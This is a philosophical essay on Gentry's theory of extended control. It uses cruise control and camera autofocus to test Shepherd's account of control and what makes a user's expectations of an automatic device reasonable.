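# When Relying on an Automated Device Extends a Person's Control: Reasonable and Unreasonable Expectations

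## Control, reliance and the idea of extended control

Extended control is an idea in the philosophy of action about people who use automatic devices. A device here is an artifact, such as a thermostat or a car's cruise control, that carries out part of a task by itself once a person engages it. People rely on such devices daily, acting in ways that succeed only if the device does its part. They would ordinarily describe this as using a tool. In *Extended Control Systems*, the philosopher Hunter Gentry (2020) makes the stronger claim that, under certain conditions, the person and the device form a single system, and control over the task runs through both. One condition is that the person has reasonable expectations of what the device will do.

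### Two cases

Gentry starts with two stories. In the first, a driver called Caroline is on an empty highway with a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, and she knows that the police often patrol it. She will be on this road for at least an hour and doesn't want to watch her speed the whole way, so she turns on cruise control.

Caroline hands over only the task of keeping the car's speed at one value. She still steers, watches the road and decides when to slow down or stop. She also chooses the value. *The Things We Do* describes a typical design in which pushing the "set" button gives the system an electrical signal for the car's speed at that moment. The device compares this signal with another for the actual speed, and varies its output to keep the two the same or very nearly so.

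In the second story, a sports photographer is on the sideline of a 100-metre dash that lasts less than 15 seconds. He leaves the focusing to the camera but still decides where to point it and when to press the shutter. He comes away with many clear photos.

Caroline and the photographer benefit from their devices in different ways. Caroline could hold 65 without help, but cruise control frees her from having to pay attention to her speed for an hour. The photographer may get a better result with autofocus than he could by hand, since the scene changes in fractions of a second. Gentry thinks both devices play the same role in these activities that motor control, the largely automatic processes by which the body moves its own limbs, plays in ordinary movement. Someone who wants to get up from a chair does not work out what each muscle should do. She expects her legs to produce the right movements,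 which leaves her attention free for whatever she got up to do.

### What it is to control something

The comparison needs a definition of control that does not apply only to people. Gentry borrows one from Daniel Dennett's book *Elbow Room*, where A controls B if and only if A can bring B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Dennett adds that if B is capable of some state, and A wants B in that state but has no way of getting it there, then to that extent A does not control B. Control therefore comes in degrees, and its scope depends on what B can do. Caroline's car cannot fly, for example, so her inability to make it fly does not count as a lack of control over it.

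Dennett allows a looser reading of "wants", a word that sounds as if it applies only to creatures with minds. Gentry rephrases it as A having the goal that B move into a certain state. A device can have a goal in this limited sense because its designers gave it a function. Gentry says he is not recommending Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

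The definition applies twice to the photographer's case. First, let A be the photographer and B the autofocus. He wants the autofocus on, and he can turn it on. Now let A be the autofocus and B the lens. The lens has a range of positions, the goal is the one that brings the runner into focus, and the autofocus can move the lens there. The photographer therefore controls the autofocus, which in turn controls the lens. Caroline's case has the same two layers, though she does a little more at the upper one because she also picks the speed.

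Engineers call this kind of arrangement supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, whom Gentry quotes, describes a human supervisor who gives instructions to a computer and gets feedback through it, while the computer runs the control loop over the process below. A chain in which one controller works another could be one system or two, so Gentry needs more than the chain to reach his conclusion.

Control also requires more than causing something to happen. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, uses remote control and ballistic trajectories to distinguish control from causation. A person who throws a stone causes it to land where it does, but she cannot correct for a gust of wind once the stone has left her hand, as the pilot of a remote-controlled plane can.

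Control engineering has a related distinction, between open and closed loops, which Gentry explains with a toaster. A standard toaster is an open loop. Once someone has set it, it heats the bread until the timer runs out. It receives no information about the bread, so a slice from the freezer gets exactly as long as a fresh one. A toaster would be a closed loop if it sensed how dark the bread was and used that feedback to adjust what it did until the bread reached the shade the person chose. Gentry says closed loops are more flexible and less prone to error, provided the feedback mechanism is working. If the sensor registered every slice as pale, the toaster would go on heating long after a timer would have stopped it.

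Cruise control and autofocus are both closed loops. Gentry's paper is less clear about whether an open loop can control anything at all. When he introduces the toaster, he treats feedback as a matter of degree, so a closed loop has more control than its open counterpart. Later he writes that feedback is necessary, because it is hard to see how an artifact could count as a controller without it. The stricter version fits the rest of his theory better. It means that a person using an ordinary toaster has not extended her control to it, however much she relies on it. The loop is closed only if someone checks the bread and pops it up early.

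### From the extended mind to extended control

The idea that a person's capacities might extend into her equipment is older than Gentry's paper. Clark and Chalmers gave its best-known statement in *The Extended Mind* (1998), where they argued that thinking can extend beyond the skull. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. They cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players rotate shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they fit. Clark and Chalmers reason that if a process would count as thinking when it happened in the head, it should also count when part of it happens on a screen.

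Clark and Chalmers's central example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, finds in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory works normally, hears of the same exhibition, recalls the address and walks there too. Everyone agrees that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook serves the same function for him as Inga's memory does for her.

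In their view, Otto's notebook qualifies, though not every notebook would, because he consults it constantly, can easily get the information when he wants it, and automatically accepts what he finds. They add, less confidently, that he consciously endorsed each entry in the past. Much of this concerns Otto's attitude, and his automatic acceptance in particular resembles that of the photographer who does not question his autofocus.

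But accepting an entry does not make it correct. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there. On their view, he has a false belief, and the notebook that holds it is still part of his mind. Gentry is stricter about error, though he discusses a different kind of mistake. In his theory, a person who is wrong about what the device can do for her may fail to form a system with it at all.

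Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, critics of the extended mind, have made two demands that bear on any theory of this type. Piredda (2017), who defends the view, counts them among its main criticisms in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*. Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke that the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician.

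One demand is that theorists define the property they say is extended. Before claiming that thinking takes place in notebooks, they should have an account of what makes any process a case of thinking, which Adams and Aizawa call a "mark of the cognitive". Adams and Aizawa offer a partial account, on which thinking must involve states whose meaning, unlike a stop sign's, does not come from a convention. They also concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what thinking is. The philosopher Robert Rupert similarly asks for a principle that marks where the thinking system ends. Gentry reads these critics as requiring an account of the underlying mechanisms, not just a list of what is connected to what.

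The other demand is not to infer that one thing is part of another because the two are connected. The nerve cells that run to a muscle directly make it contract, yet they are not part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa apply the same reasoning to notebooks and rocks. If someone always keeps a rock to hand, uses it often and trusts it implicitly, it does not follow that the rock is part of her memory. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, where coupling means being connected to something and constitution means being part of it. A critic can accept every claim about how Otto depends on his notebook and still hold that all his thinking happens in his head.

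Gentry accepts both demands as constraints on his own theory, but replaces his predecessors' "cognition" with "control". He must then explain what control is in a way that shows why a camera's autofocus has it, and he draws on the philosopher Josh Shepherd to do so. He must also explain why the photographer and the autofocus count as one system rather than two interacting controllers, and give a reason beyond the fact that the photographer switches the autofocus on.

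### Three criteria and what they leave open

Gentry gives three conditions for control to extend from a person to a device. First, the device must process information about the thing it controls and maintain that control on its own. Second, the person must expect outputs that the device can actually produce and that serve her goal. Third, she must delegate the subtask by engaging the device, so that its working depends on her act and it takes on a subgoal contained in her larger intention. For example, the intention to take clear photos contains the subgoal of focusing.

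When nothing goes wrong, both stories meet all three conditions. Caroline's cruise control measures the car's speed and corrects it without her. She wants and expects it to hold 65, which it can do. It runs because she engaged it.

Gentry describes the criteria as "minimal benchmarks" and says that he is not offering necessary and sufficient conditions, which would settle every case. He wants to describe the dimensions along which person and device come together, and to make the requirements strict enough to answer the objection that extended control is too easy to achieve. This modesty is reasonable for a first attempt at a theory, but it is hard to reconcile with how he uses the expectation criterion. He writes that if the person's expectations are unreasonable, the delegation relation does not hold and the person and device are not functionally integrated, meaning that they do not work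 together as parts of one controlled activity. Reasonable expectation therefore sounds very much like a necessary condition.

Much then depends on what makes an expectation reasonable. Suppose that Caroline, an hour into her drive, comes up behind a slow truck. Her cruise control is the ordinary kind that only holds a speed, but she has been assuming that it will also slow the car down for traffic. She had at least two expectations of the device when she engaged it, one right and one wrong. It is not obvious which of them should count, or whether the wrong one undermines the others.

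It might also matter where she got the idea. Gentry traces some expectations to marketing and to dealings with other people and artifacts, and others to a person's own past use of a device. Caroline may have seen an advertisement for a different model, or driven her sister's newer car for a week. Either would explain her mistake, and perhaps one excuses it better than the other, but neither changes what her own car can do.

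Gentry says that the cruise control is still a controller when a user's expectation fails, because a false belief does not take away a device's mechanisms. It still holds the car at 65, and does so because Caroline pressed the button. But if her expectation was unreasonable, Gentry's theory implies that she never properly delegated anything to it, and what she did instead still needs explaining.

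## How a device controls something, and how control is measured

If Caroline's cruise control is still a controller when she is wrong about what it does, Gentry needs an account of control that a device can satisfy regardless of what its user believes. Dennett's definition is a start, but it gives no clear way to distinguish control from luck or to measure how much control someone has. Gentry does both using Joshua Shepherd's theory of control, which was about people.

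### Control and luck

Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, tells the story of Frankie, a baseball player who tends to strike out and has never hit a home run. At practice, his coach puts the ball on a stand, and Frankie hits the stand more often than the ball. But a film he saw recently convinced him that he only needs to believe in himself. So he shuts his eyes, intends to swing hard and hit a home run, and swings. The ball lands just beyond the fence.

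Frankie did what he intended to do, and his intention caused it. Shepherd nevertheless denies that the home run was an exercise of control, although he allows that the blind swing was one to some small degree. It is tempting to say that Frankie's intention did not cause the home run in the right way. The trouble is that philosophers have no agreed account of what the right way is, and if it only means "in a controlled way", the definition is circular. Shepherd gets around this by asking what the person would do on other occasions. On his definition, an agent exercises control in service of an intention, to degree D, if and only if:

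- (a) her behaviour matches the content of the intention to at least degree D;
- (b) her behaviour is within her normal range, judged across a large and well-selected set of circumstances that includes the actual one;
- (c) the causal route that produced her behaviour is among those that normally produce her successes at that level across the same set.

Shepherd takes the content of an intention to be a plan. A basketball player's plan might be to square up to the basket, aim just beyond the front of the rim, follow through and make the shot. Clause (a) concerns how closely her behaviour fits the plan, and it allows for near misses. If she wants the ball to go in without touching anything but it clips the rim on the way, she has still exercised a good deal of control.

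Frankie easily passes (a) but fails (b), because a home run is far outside what he normally produces. If the ball had come in an inch higher or a mile an hour faster, he would very probably have missed it. He also fails (c), because he has no regular way of hitting home runs, so this swing can't be an instance of one.

Another of Shepherd's examples shows why he needs (c) as well as (b). Suppose a golfer who can usually put the ball in the middle of the fairway tries to do so, but this time the ball heads for the woods, hits a tree and bounces back to where she wanted it. She meets (b), because the result is well within her normal range, but she fails (c), because she doesn't normally succeed by bouncing the ball off a tree.

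Shepherd also has a principle about noise, meaning small variations that no relevant difference in the performance explains. Dwight makes half of his free throws. If he takes two shots in the same way and only the first goes in, he exercised the same degree of control in both. A single result, whether a free throw or a sharp photograph, is therefore poor evidence of how much control someone has.

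### The success rate

Frankie's case is about exercising control on one occasion. To measure how much control a person has, Shepherd fixes an intention, a level of accuracy, and a set of circumstances in which the person has that intention and tries to carry it out. Her degree of control is then a proportion:

degree of control = circumstances in which she reaches that level or better ÷ all the circumstances in the set

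His example is Bill, who is throwing darts at a bullseye. In 100 circumstances, Bill hits the bullseye 11 times, gets within one inch of it 46 times, and gets within five inches 82 times, so his success rates at these three levels of precision are 0.11, 0.46 and 0.82. All three rates describe the same throws, and none is a truer measure of Bill's control than the others. If he only needs to hit the board, 0.82 may be the relevant rate.

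The circumstances in the set are mostly hypothetical, so 100 actual throws would only be evidence for the success rate. Shepherd says, roughly, that a set is well-selected if it gives an interesting measure of the control in question, which leaves a lot to judgement. He is firmer that the set must be large enough, because a set containing only Frankie's home run and one miss would give Frankie a success rate of 0.5 and rank him as the greatest hitter in the history of the game.

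The choice of circumstances can greatly change the measured degree of control. Shepherd describes an amateur who is pretty good at darts in his own pub with his own darts, but who gets distracted in other pubs or with other darts. Measured at home, he might not be far behind a professional. Across many venues he would do much worse, while the professional would do well almost anywhere. Shepherd calls control "narrow" when the measurement holds the surroundings constant and "wide" when it lets them vary. He draws a separate distinction for motives that interfere, such as fear. Nic makes 91 per cent of his free throws, but last week he missed two that would have won the game, and with another game depending on him he misses again. If only such moments were counted, his success rate would be well below 91 per cent.

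One might object that if the answer depends on who picks the circumstances, there is no fact about how much control Bill has. Shepherd partly agrees, since he thinks that talk of someone's total control "should not be taken to refer to anything precise". In *The Shape of Agency* (2021), he imagines an agent who scores 0.8 across one set of circumstances, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across a third. If the sets were the same size, the average would be about 0.59, but the average wouldn't show how badly the agent did in the third set. Shepherd prefers to keep the figures separate and to think of control as a distribution with many dimensions. This seems right for devices too. An autofocus may do well at noon and badly at dusk, and both figures are facts about it. Someone who says that a camera controls its focus is therefore making a claim about some range of conditions, and ought to be able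 to specify that range.

The 2021 book also revises the definition of exercising control. Shepherd replaces intentions with "plan-states", a wider class of mental states that set out something to do and a way of doing it. He adds a fourth clause, that the plan-state must be among the causes of the behaviour. He is also stricter about the set of circumstances. Suppose Tormund is anxious but well rested, and performs well. This is unusual compared with other times when he is anxious, but normal compared with times when he is well rested. The older definition allows either comparison. The new one starts from Tormund's actual situation and builds all the relevant factors into the set, including his anxiety and his rest.

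Shepherd says little about tools. He notes that people become adept with them and that a tool can increase what a person is able to do, so anyone measuring control has to decide which tools the person has to hand. The difference between our photographer's success rates with autofocus on and off would be a fair measure of how much it helps him. In a footnote to the earlier paper, Shepherd finds it plausible that an agent's physical constitution extends to relevant tools in her surroundings. If it does, a sticking focus motor would be a fault in the photographer, like a sprained wrist; if it doesn't, the motor would be a difficulty in his surroundings, like bad light. The number of sharp photos would be the same either way, so success rates alone cannot settle whether the camera is part of the photographer.

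### Goals in place of intentions

Cameras do not have intentions in the ordinary sense, so Gentry replaces the intention in Shepherd's definition with "a goal (or derived intention)" and cites the footnote about tools as a sign that Shepherd would not object. The footnote does not support the change. On the footnote's account, a tool can become part of an agent who has her own intentions, but it does not follow that the tool itself can have something that stands in for an intention.

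Other parts of Shepherd's work provide better support. In the 2013 paper he also defines control with respect to a goal, because two darts players may both be aiming for a triple-twenty while following very different plans, and comparing them requires a shared standard. That definition still requires the agent to try to reach the goal, and it is odd to say that a camera tries. The 2021 book is easier to apply to devices. There Shepherd says that engineers and biologists use the word "control" much as he does, for systems whose behaviour they can model in terms of goal-states and processes that drive the system towards them. A system can fit this description without being an agent.

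Shepherd later discusses the paramecium, a single-celled organism that reverses and moves off in a slightly different direction when it meets an obstacle. A biologist might say it has the goal of avoiding obstacles, and Shepherd thinks whether this is legitimate may depend on how good the resulting model is, for example on whether avoiding obstacles helps the organism survive. A camera isn't alive, so survival can't be the standard for its autofocus. But Shepherd also allows standards based on what something contributes to a larger system, and autofocus contributes to taking photographs by focusing the lens.

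The replacement is therefore legitimate for measurement, because once we have a goal, we can count an autofocus's successes just as we count Bill's. But it causes a problem for clause (a). In Gentry's version, the test is still whether behaviour approximates the "representational content" of the goal, yet he later says that a controller need not represent its goal as such. If it doesn't, the camera may have no content for the lens's movement to match, only a standard in the designers' specification or the photographer's head. It would be simpler to drop "representational content" and ask how close the lens comes to the goal.

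The replacement also leaves open whose control it is. Shepherd thinks that the early stages of visual processing are plausibly controlled, but that this control belongs to a subsystem within the person, so she doesn't exercise it herself. Someone could likewise say that autofocus controls the lens but that this control is not the photographer's. Gentry therefore needs his other two criteria, expectation and delegation, as well as an account of controllers.

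Gentry uses the rewritten definition to identify three properties to look for in a device. The first, guiding action appropriately, means steering behaviour towards the desired outcome and comes from clause (a). The second, flexible repeatability, comes from clause (b). Gentry illustrates it with a pitcher who can throw an 80-mile-an-hour curveball in rain and snow as well as in perfect conditions. The third, information processing, does not correspond to any of Shepherd's clauses. Gentry adds it because he thinks a system can guide action appropriately only if it is flexible, and can be flexible only if it processes information about what it controls.

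No property on this list is specific to clause (c), although Gentry later includes the absence of causal deviance among the conditions that the camera has met. The information-processing requirement excludes some of the same cases. Suppose the lens has jammed at a distance of ten metres, and a runner happens to be ten metres away when the photographer presses the shutter. The photo comes out sharp, but not because the camera measured the distance to the runner, so the camera is in the same position as Frankie.

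Gentry's requirement that a controller have feedback is nevertheless stricter than Shepherd's measure. An ordinary toaster, which has no feedback, might brown nearly all slices to the right shade if they are identical and at room temperature, but its success rate drops when some come from the freezer. On Shepherd's measure, the toaster has a lot of narrow control and not much wide control, and feedback is one way to get more wide control. The toaster's success with identical slices therefore counts at least partly against Gentry's requirement.

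### How the camera finds focus

Gentry's worked example of a controller is phase-detection autofocus in a digital single-lens reflex (DSLR) camera. A mirror sits between the camera's lens and the image sensor that records the photograph. It reflects most of the incoming light up through a prism to the viewfinder, so the photographer sees the scene through the lens. Part of the mirror is translucent and lets some light through to a smaller mirror behind it, which reflects that light onto a separate focus sensor.

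The optics at the focus sensor form two images, one from light that entered through one side of the lens and one from light that entered through the opposite side. The images line up when the subject is in focus and are shifted relative to each other when it isn't. The direction of the shift shows which way the lens has to move, and its size shows how far. The camera calculates the movement and sends a correction signal, and a motor moves the lens. Once the images line up, the camera beeps or shows a green dot in the viewfinder. When the photographer takes the picture, both mirrors flip up and the light goes straight to the image sensor.

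The smaller mirror only reflects light, and the focus sensor receives two images whether or not the subject is in focus. Gentry describes the mirror as splitting the light in two when the image is out of focus, but this small error does not weaken his argument.

Gentry says that the system "continuously measures for focus" and is therefore a closed loop. In principle, the system could focus with one measurement. According to the technical explainer *Autofocus*, the measured shift is enough to send the lens directly to the correct position without hunting back and forth, which is why phase detection is faster than the main alternative. In practice, the camera usually moves the lens close to the correct position and then measures again to refine that position.

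*Autofocus in EOS DSLR cameras*, a series on a photography forum, describes the sequence for Canon's cameras in more detail. The camera body commands the lens to move its focusing mechanism a certain number of steps. The lens does so and reports back, and the body checks the focus again. If the error is still too large, the body commands another movement. The photographer can sometimes see this on the lens's distance scale, which moves most of the way, pauses briefly and then moves again. Another post on the forum, *AF strategy AF calibration*, describes the process as a closed loop with an open-loop stage inside it. Canon's cameras do not use the alternative method of moving the lens slowly and checking the focus throughout the movement.

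Although these accounts come from enthusiasts and not Canon, they agree with the explainer. Gentry is right that the system is a closed loop, but "continuously" is too strong, because correction comes only after each movement. During the movement, the lens is more like Dennett's thrown stone than his remote-controlled plane. A camera that measured once, moved the lens and took the picture without checking would be a harder case for Gentry. It would get no feedback on the result, but it would have information about the lens before it acted, which a toaster never has about the bread.

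The alternative method, contrast detection, is a clearer example of a closed loop. Lensrentals (2010), a camera rental company, explains that the camera measures the contrast in the image, moves the lens a little and measures again. If the contrast has gone up, the camera keeps moving the lens in the same direction. The lens has to go slightly past the best position before the camera can detect it, and then the camera moves the lens back. Gentry mentions contrast detection only in a footnote, where he says that his arguments should apply to it as well, and they apply to it somewhat better than to the other method.

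Another advantage of contrast detection for his purposes is that it measures the image on the sensor that will record the photograph, whereas phase detection in a DSLR measures an image on a separate focus sensor. Photography Life's *How Phase Detection Autofocus Works* points out that the two sensors must therefore be exactly the same distance from the lens mount. If either is even slightly out of place, the focus will be wrong, and measuring again will not help because the error will be the same each time. The camera will line up its two images perfectly, beep, and take a blurred photograph, so it will have an excellent success rate at aligning images on the focus sensor but a terrible one at taking sharp photos.

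Even a properly adjusted system may do worse than a person under some conditions. Lensrentals' *Autofocus Reality Part 2* (2012) reports a bench test of a Canon 50mm lens in which the tester's manual focusing was about as good as contrast detection, while phase detection gave more variable results. The test involved one tester, one lens and no moving subject. Gentry suggests, without giving measurements, that phase detection may adapt to a changing scene more flexibly than photographers do, which is easy to believe for a 100-metre dash. The two claims are compatible because they apply to different conditions.

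### What the correction signal means

Gentry thinks that a controller must process information, not just have a chain of causes between sensor and motor. This information must be semantic, meaning that it is about something. That is more demanding than the sense the mathematician Claude Shannon made standard, in which a signal carries information if it reduces uncertainty about which of several possible messages the sender selected, whatever the messages are about. Some semantic information is factual, and some is instructional, which directs something to happen. Gentry argues that the correction signal is an instruction because it is about how the lens is to move and its function is to make the lens move that way.

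Gentry uses an idea from the philosopher Fred Dretske to explain how a signal in a camera could be about anything. Smoke indicates fire because fires cause smoke. Gentry adds that the camera's designers selected its signals for what they indicate and gave them a role. He accepts that the signals' meaning is derived, because the designers assigned it, but he thinks this makes them no less meaningful.

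Indication alone cannot explain how the correction signal is about the lens movement. Smoke indicates the fire that caused it, but the correction signal causes the lens movement, so it does not indicate the movement in the same way. It can indicate the shift between the two images, because that shift produced it. Gentry notes that the lens's new position indicates something about its cause, but this makes the position informative about the signal, when he needs the signal to be about the position. To get from "the images are this far apart" to "move the lens this far", he has to rely on what the designers wanted the signal to do.

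A critic can then say that the instruction exists only for the designers. The camera contains just an electrical signal that makes a motor turn, and an engineer who calls the signal a command is describing her own purposes. Adams and Aizawa object similarly to the idea of extended thinking, since in their view artifacts, like stop signs, have no meaning of their own.

Gentry replies that a stop sign does nothing unless a driver understands it, whereas the correction signal moves the lens without anyone understanding it, and would continue to do so if all its designers were dead. The critic will answer that the electricity moves the lens and the signal's meaning has no effect. That seems correct about the movement, but the designers' purpose matters when we say that something has gone wrong. In the camera with the misplaced sensor, each signal moves the lens as far as a signal of that size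 always does. The causes all work normally, and the signal is mistaken only in relation to what someone wanted it to do.

Gentry could concede that a device's signals get their meaning from its designers and still keep most of his theory, although he writes that his account fails if artifacts cannot process semantic information. Adams and Aizawa's objection is about thinking, and Gentry claims only that the camera controls something. Shepherd's measure of control needs a goal and a count of successes, and it applies whether or not any signal has a meaning of its own.

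However, the goal also comes from outside the camera, and people other than the designers can supply one. Suppose the photographer wants the winner's face in focus, but the autofocus locks on to a runner in the next lane who is nearer the camera. If the designers' goal was a sharp image of whatever lies under the focus point, the camera has met their goal but not the photographer's. Over a hundred frames, the same camera could have very different success rates for the two goals, and which rate matters to the photographer depends on what he expected the camera to do.

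## What makes an expectation about a device reasonable

Under Gentry's test, an expectation is reasonable if the device can produce the expected output and that output serves the person's goal. Passing the test does not require much thought. For example, a photographer who wants clear pictures and relies on the autofocus to focus the lens passes even without having considered either condition.

### Cameras that shoot fire and Roombas that fight

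Gentry imagines a photographer who unreasonably expects his camera to shoot fire out of the lens, perhaps to burn his enemies. The camera has no way of doing this, so it cannot control the subtask of emitting fire. It can still focus, and would do so if he wanted a portrait of his enemies instead. Gentry compares the mismatch to a brain that sends the body unreasonable motor commands. Planning and movement would not work together, and no controlled movement would result.

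The example is clear, but it doesn't help much with ordinary mistakes, which are smaller. The man is wrong in every way, since he has no evidence that cameras emit fire and nobody makes them for that purpose. When Caroline assumed that her cruise control would slow down for a truck, her goal was sensible and she was wrong only about her own car. The simplest way to apply Gentry's test to her is one subtask at a time, so that she passes for holding a speed and fails for slowing down in traffic. Gentry doesn't say this himself, but it fits his remark that the camera can still control focusing when its user expects fire.

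The requirement that the output serve the person's goal has less to do with reasonableness than it seems. Suppose a photographer at a funeral correctly expects his camera's autofocus to beep when it finds focus, though he wants it to stay silent. His expectation is reasonable in the ordinary sense, even though the camera doesn't suit the occasion.

Gentry also allows that people can change what a device is for. Some owners of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, have attached knives to their machines and shut them in an enclosure to fight. An owner who once wanted a clean floor now wants to win a bet, and she expects her Roomba to destroy its opponent. Gentry thinks her new expectation makes sense given the Roomba's function. But in a footnote he commits himself to a teleological notion of function, on which a thing's function is what it is for and not just what it causes. The Roomba's designers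 made it for vacuuming, so if its function comes only from them, the owner's expectation does not fit that function.

So Gentry needs the people with the knives to be able to give the Roomba a new function. *Developing Plans of Use* (Vermaas and Houkes, 2003) explains how this could work. It defines designing as developing a plan for using an object and communicating it to other people. Anyone who does this is a designer, even if the plan is a new use for an existing object. On this view, whoever first showed other people how to make Roombas fight was designing something.

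Even then, the fighting Roomba may not meet Gentry's other conditions. With a knife attached it can damage its opponent, so the owner expects something possible. But Gentry describes nothing that would tell the machine where the opponent is. If it just drives around with a knife on it, it doesn't control the fight, and her control doesn't extend to the fight either. He is more careful about a camera rebuilt as a paintball gun. This would take major changes to the mechanism, and he says it isn't clear whether the result would still be a controller. To find out, one would have to look for the properties of control in its behaviour, and then for the structures that produce them. Someone could correctly expect it to fire paintballs while this question remained open.

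### Fit and evidence

People usually call an expectation reasonable when there is good evidence for it. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast is reasonable even if it stays dry. Gentry's test concerns how well the expectation fits the device and doesn't require evidence. Four imagined situations in which a photographer relies on the same camera illustrate the difference.

| Situation | Can the camera do what he expects? | Does he have good evidence that it can? | Gentry's test |
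|---|---|---|---|
| He has used the camera for a year and expects it to focus. | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| He has just borrowed it and assumes that it has autofocus because the strap is red. | Yes | No | Pass |
| A knock last night moved its focus sensor. It still beeps, but the photos will be blurred. He expects it to focus as usual. | No | Yes | Fail |
| He expects it to shoot fire. | No | No | Fail |

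In the red strap case, the photographer makes a lucky guess, and I think Gentry is right to accept it, at least for that afternoon. The camera focuses as well for the photographer as for its owner, and by the same mechanism. Frankie's home run was different because luck affected the swing itself, whereas here it only explains how the photographer came to have a true belief.

The camera with the displaced sensor is a harder case. It fails Gentry's test, and certainly nobody is controlling the sharpness of its photos. But it is strange to call the photographer's expectation unreasonable when a year of good pictures supports it and the camera still beeps. Gentry's wording also supports both verdicts. He says that the device must be able to produce the output, which this one can't. But he also says that the expectation must be reasonable given the device's function, and focusing is still this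 camera's function, since we call it broken for failing to focus.

It would be better to say that the expectation was reasonable and that the camera failed Gentry's condition on devices, because it no longer controls sharpness. On either description, relying on the camera does not extend the person's control. But the choice of description matters if anyone uses the theory to decide who is responsible for a failure. Gentry mentions this as a possible application but takes no position on whether control bears on responsibility.

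There is a theory that uses nearly the same conditions as Gentry's but relies on evidence instead of fit. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, start from what they call a use plan, a series of considered actions that someone takes to reach a goal and that includes handling some object. The use plan for a blow-dryer includes plugging it in, switching it on and moving it so that warm air flows over the hair. A person justifiably ascribes a function to an object, relative to a use plan, if and only if:

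- she believes that the object has the capacity in question;
- she believes that the plan reaches its goal partly because of that capacity;
- she can justify these beliefs;
- she has communicated the plan and testified to these beliefs, or has received the plan with testimony that its designer holds them.

Gentry's test requires two things to be true: that the device can do something and that this will help the user reach her goal. Houkes and Vermaas instead require her to believe both and to be able to justify her belief. The two theories therefore lead to opposite verdicts on the mixed cases in the table. If the photographer with the displaced sensor learned about autofocus from the manual, he meets all four conditions. The man with the red strap does not, because he can't justify his belief.

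The two theories don't really conflict, because they answer different questions. Houkes and Vermaas ask when someone may say what an object is for, and a user can be justified in saying this even if the particular object she has is faulty. Gentry asks when a person and a device jointly control something. A device can fail to focus a lens even when the person's belief that it will is well justified, so joint control must depend in some way on whether the belief is true.

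Vermaas and Houkes's work on plans also shows that Gentry's test leaves out the circumstances. Their earlier paper lists the beliefs that a rational user should have before acting. John, whose hair is wet, believes that a blow-dryer will dry it, that electricity is available, and that he has the skill to use the dryer. They offer this as a reconstruction of rational use and don't claim that John thinks it all through. Separating his beliefs is still useful, because any of them might be false. A photographer at dusk can be right that his camera can focus but wrong that it will focus in this light. He passes Gentry's test as it stands, since his camera can produce the output he expects.

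It is also hard to say how much evidence is enough. *Material Culture and Technological Determinism* (MacIntyre, 2015) discusses the standards that Houkes and Vermaas set for use plans in a later book. One is that a plan must rest on justifiable beliefs about the world, oneself and the effects of one's actions. A plan to ride a bicycle across the Atlantic fails because common sense about oceans and bicycles rules it out. MacIntyre finds this appeal to public standards intuitive, "if a bit simplistic". The problem is worse for automatic devices. Some cruise controls slow down for a truck and some don't, so Caroline cannot tell by common sense whether hers will.

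### What a device will do and what it ought to do

The word "expect" is also ambiguous. It can mean to predict, as when a commuter expects the train to be late, or to set a standard, as when a teacher expects her pupils to arrive on time. The teacher can still expect this of a pupil she predicts will be late. Gentry uses both senses. His photographer expects the autofocus to perform in a certain way, but when Gentry discusses where expectations come from, he says they are about how artifacts "ought to perform".

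Many philosophers think that we can only make predictions about machines. Richard Holton, for instance, writes that we feel betrayed when a person we trust lets us down, but only disappointed when a machine does. Karen Jones holds that one can only trust things that have wills. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, quotes them both but argues that people do trust artifacts. On his account, to trust a device is to be willing to stake something of value on its performance. This involves judging that the device is likely enough to work, compared with the alternatives, to be worth relying on, and also feeling entitled to its performance. The feeling of entitlement makes trust more than a prediction. Theories that reduce trust to rational choice leave it out, and Nickel, Franssen and Kroes (2010), in *Can we make sense of the notion of trustworthy technology?*, point out that under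 such theories there is no difference in principle between trusting something and judging it reliable.

Nickel's main evidence is that people get angry with things, such as a car that won't start or a computer that won't print the last chapter of a dissertation. He argues that a failed prediction should only leave the owner curious or puzzled and lead her to revise her estimate of how likely the thing is to work. He adds that a gambler who has bet on heads has no grounds for anger at a coin that lands tails, but would take a different attitude to a coin that a vending machine failed to register.

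Nickel argues that when the driver turns the key, she relies on the ignition to fire, and the manufacturer's employees do not make it fire. Nickel makes this point in reply to the possible objection that she is really angry with the people who made the car. In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel describes our relationship to engineers as indirect because they "stand behind" the artifacts we rely on directly. The entitlement differs from legal standards of what a buyer may expect because it is not a right against anyone. It is closer to what people mean when they say the "save" button is supposed to save the document.

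I find the evidence from anger weaker than Nickel does, because people also swear at dice and at the rain. He would say that this anger isn't appropriate, but then his argument depends on judging when anger at a thing is appropriate, which already assumes that some things ought to behave in certain ways. We can draw the distinction without this evidence, though. If our photographer learns that his focus sensor is out of place, he will predict blurred photos, and he can call the camera broken only because he still holds that it ought to take sharp ones.

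The fighting Roomba is the reverse case. Its owner may have good reason to predict that it will win, but the manufacturer didn't make it to fight, and if the knife falls off she can only complain about her own work. Vermaas and Houkes similarly distinguish rational use, where the plan is a sensible means to the goal, from proper use, which follows the designers' plan. One of them has soothed a baby with the noise of a blow-dryer, which was rational but probably improper. Drying one's hair in the shower is neither. They add that users can only hope that proper use is rational, since designers may be wrong about how effective or safe their plans are.

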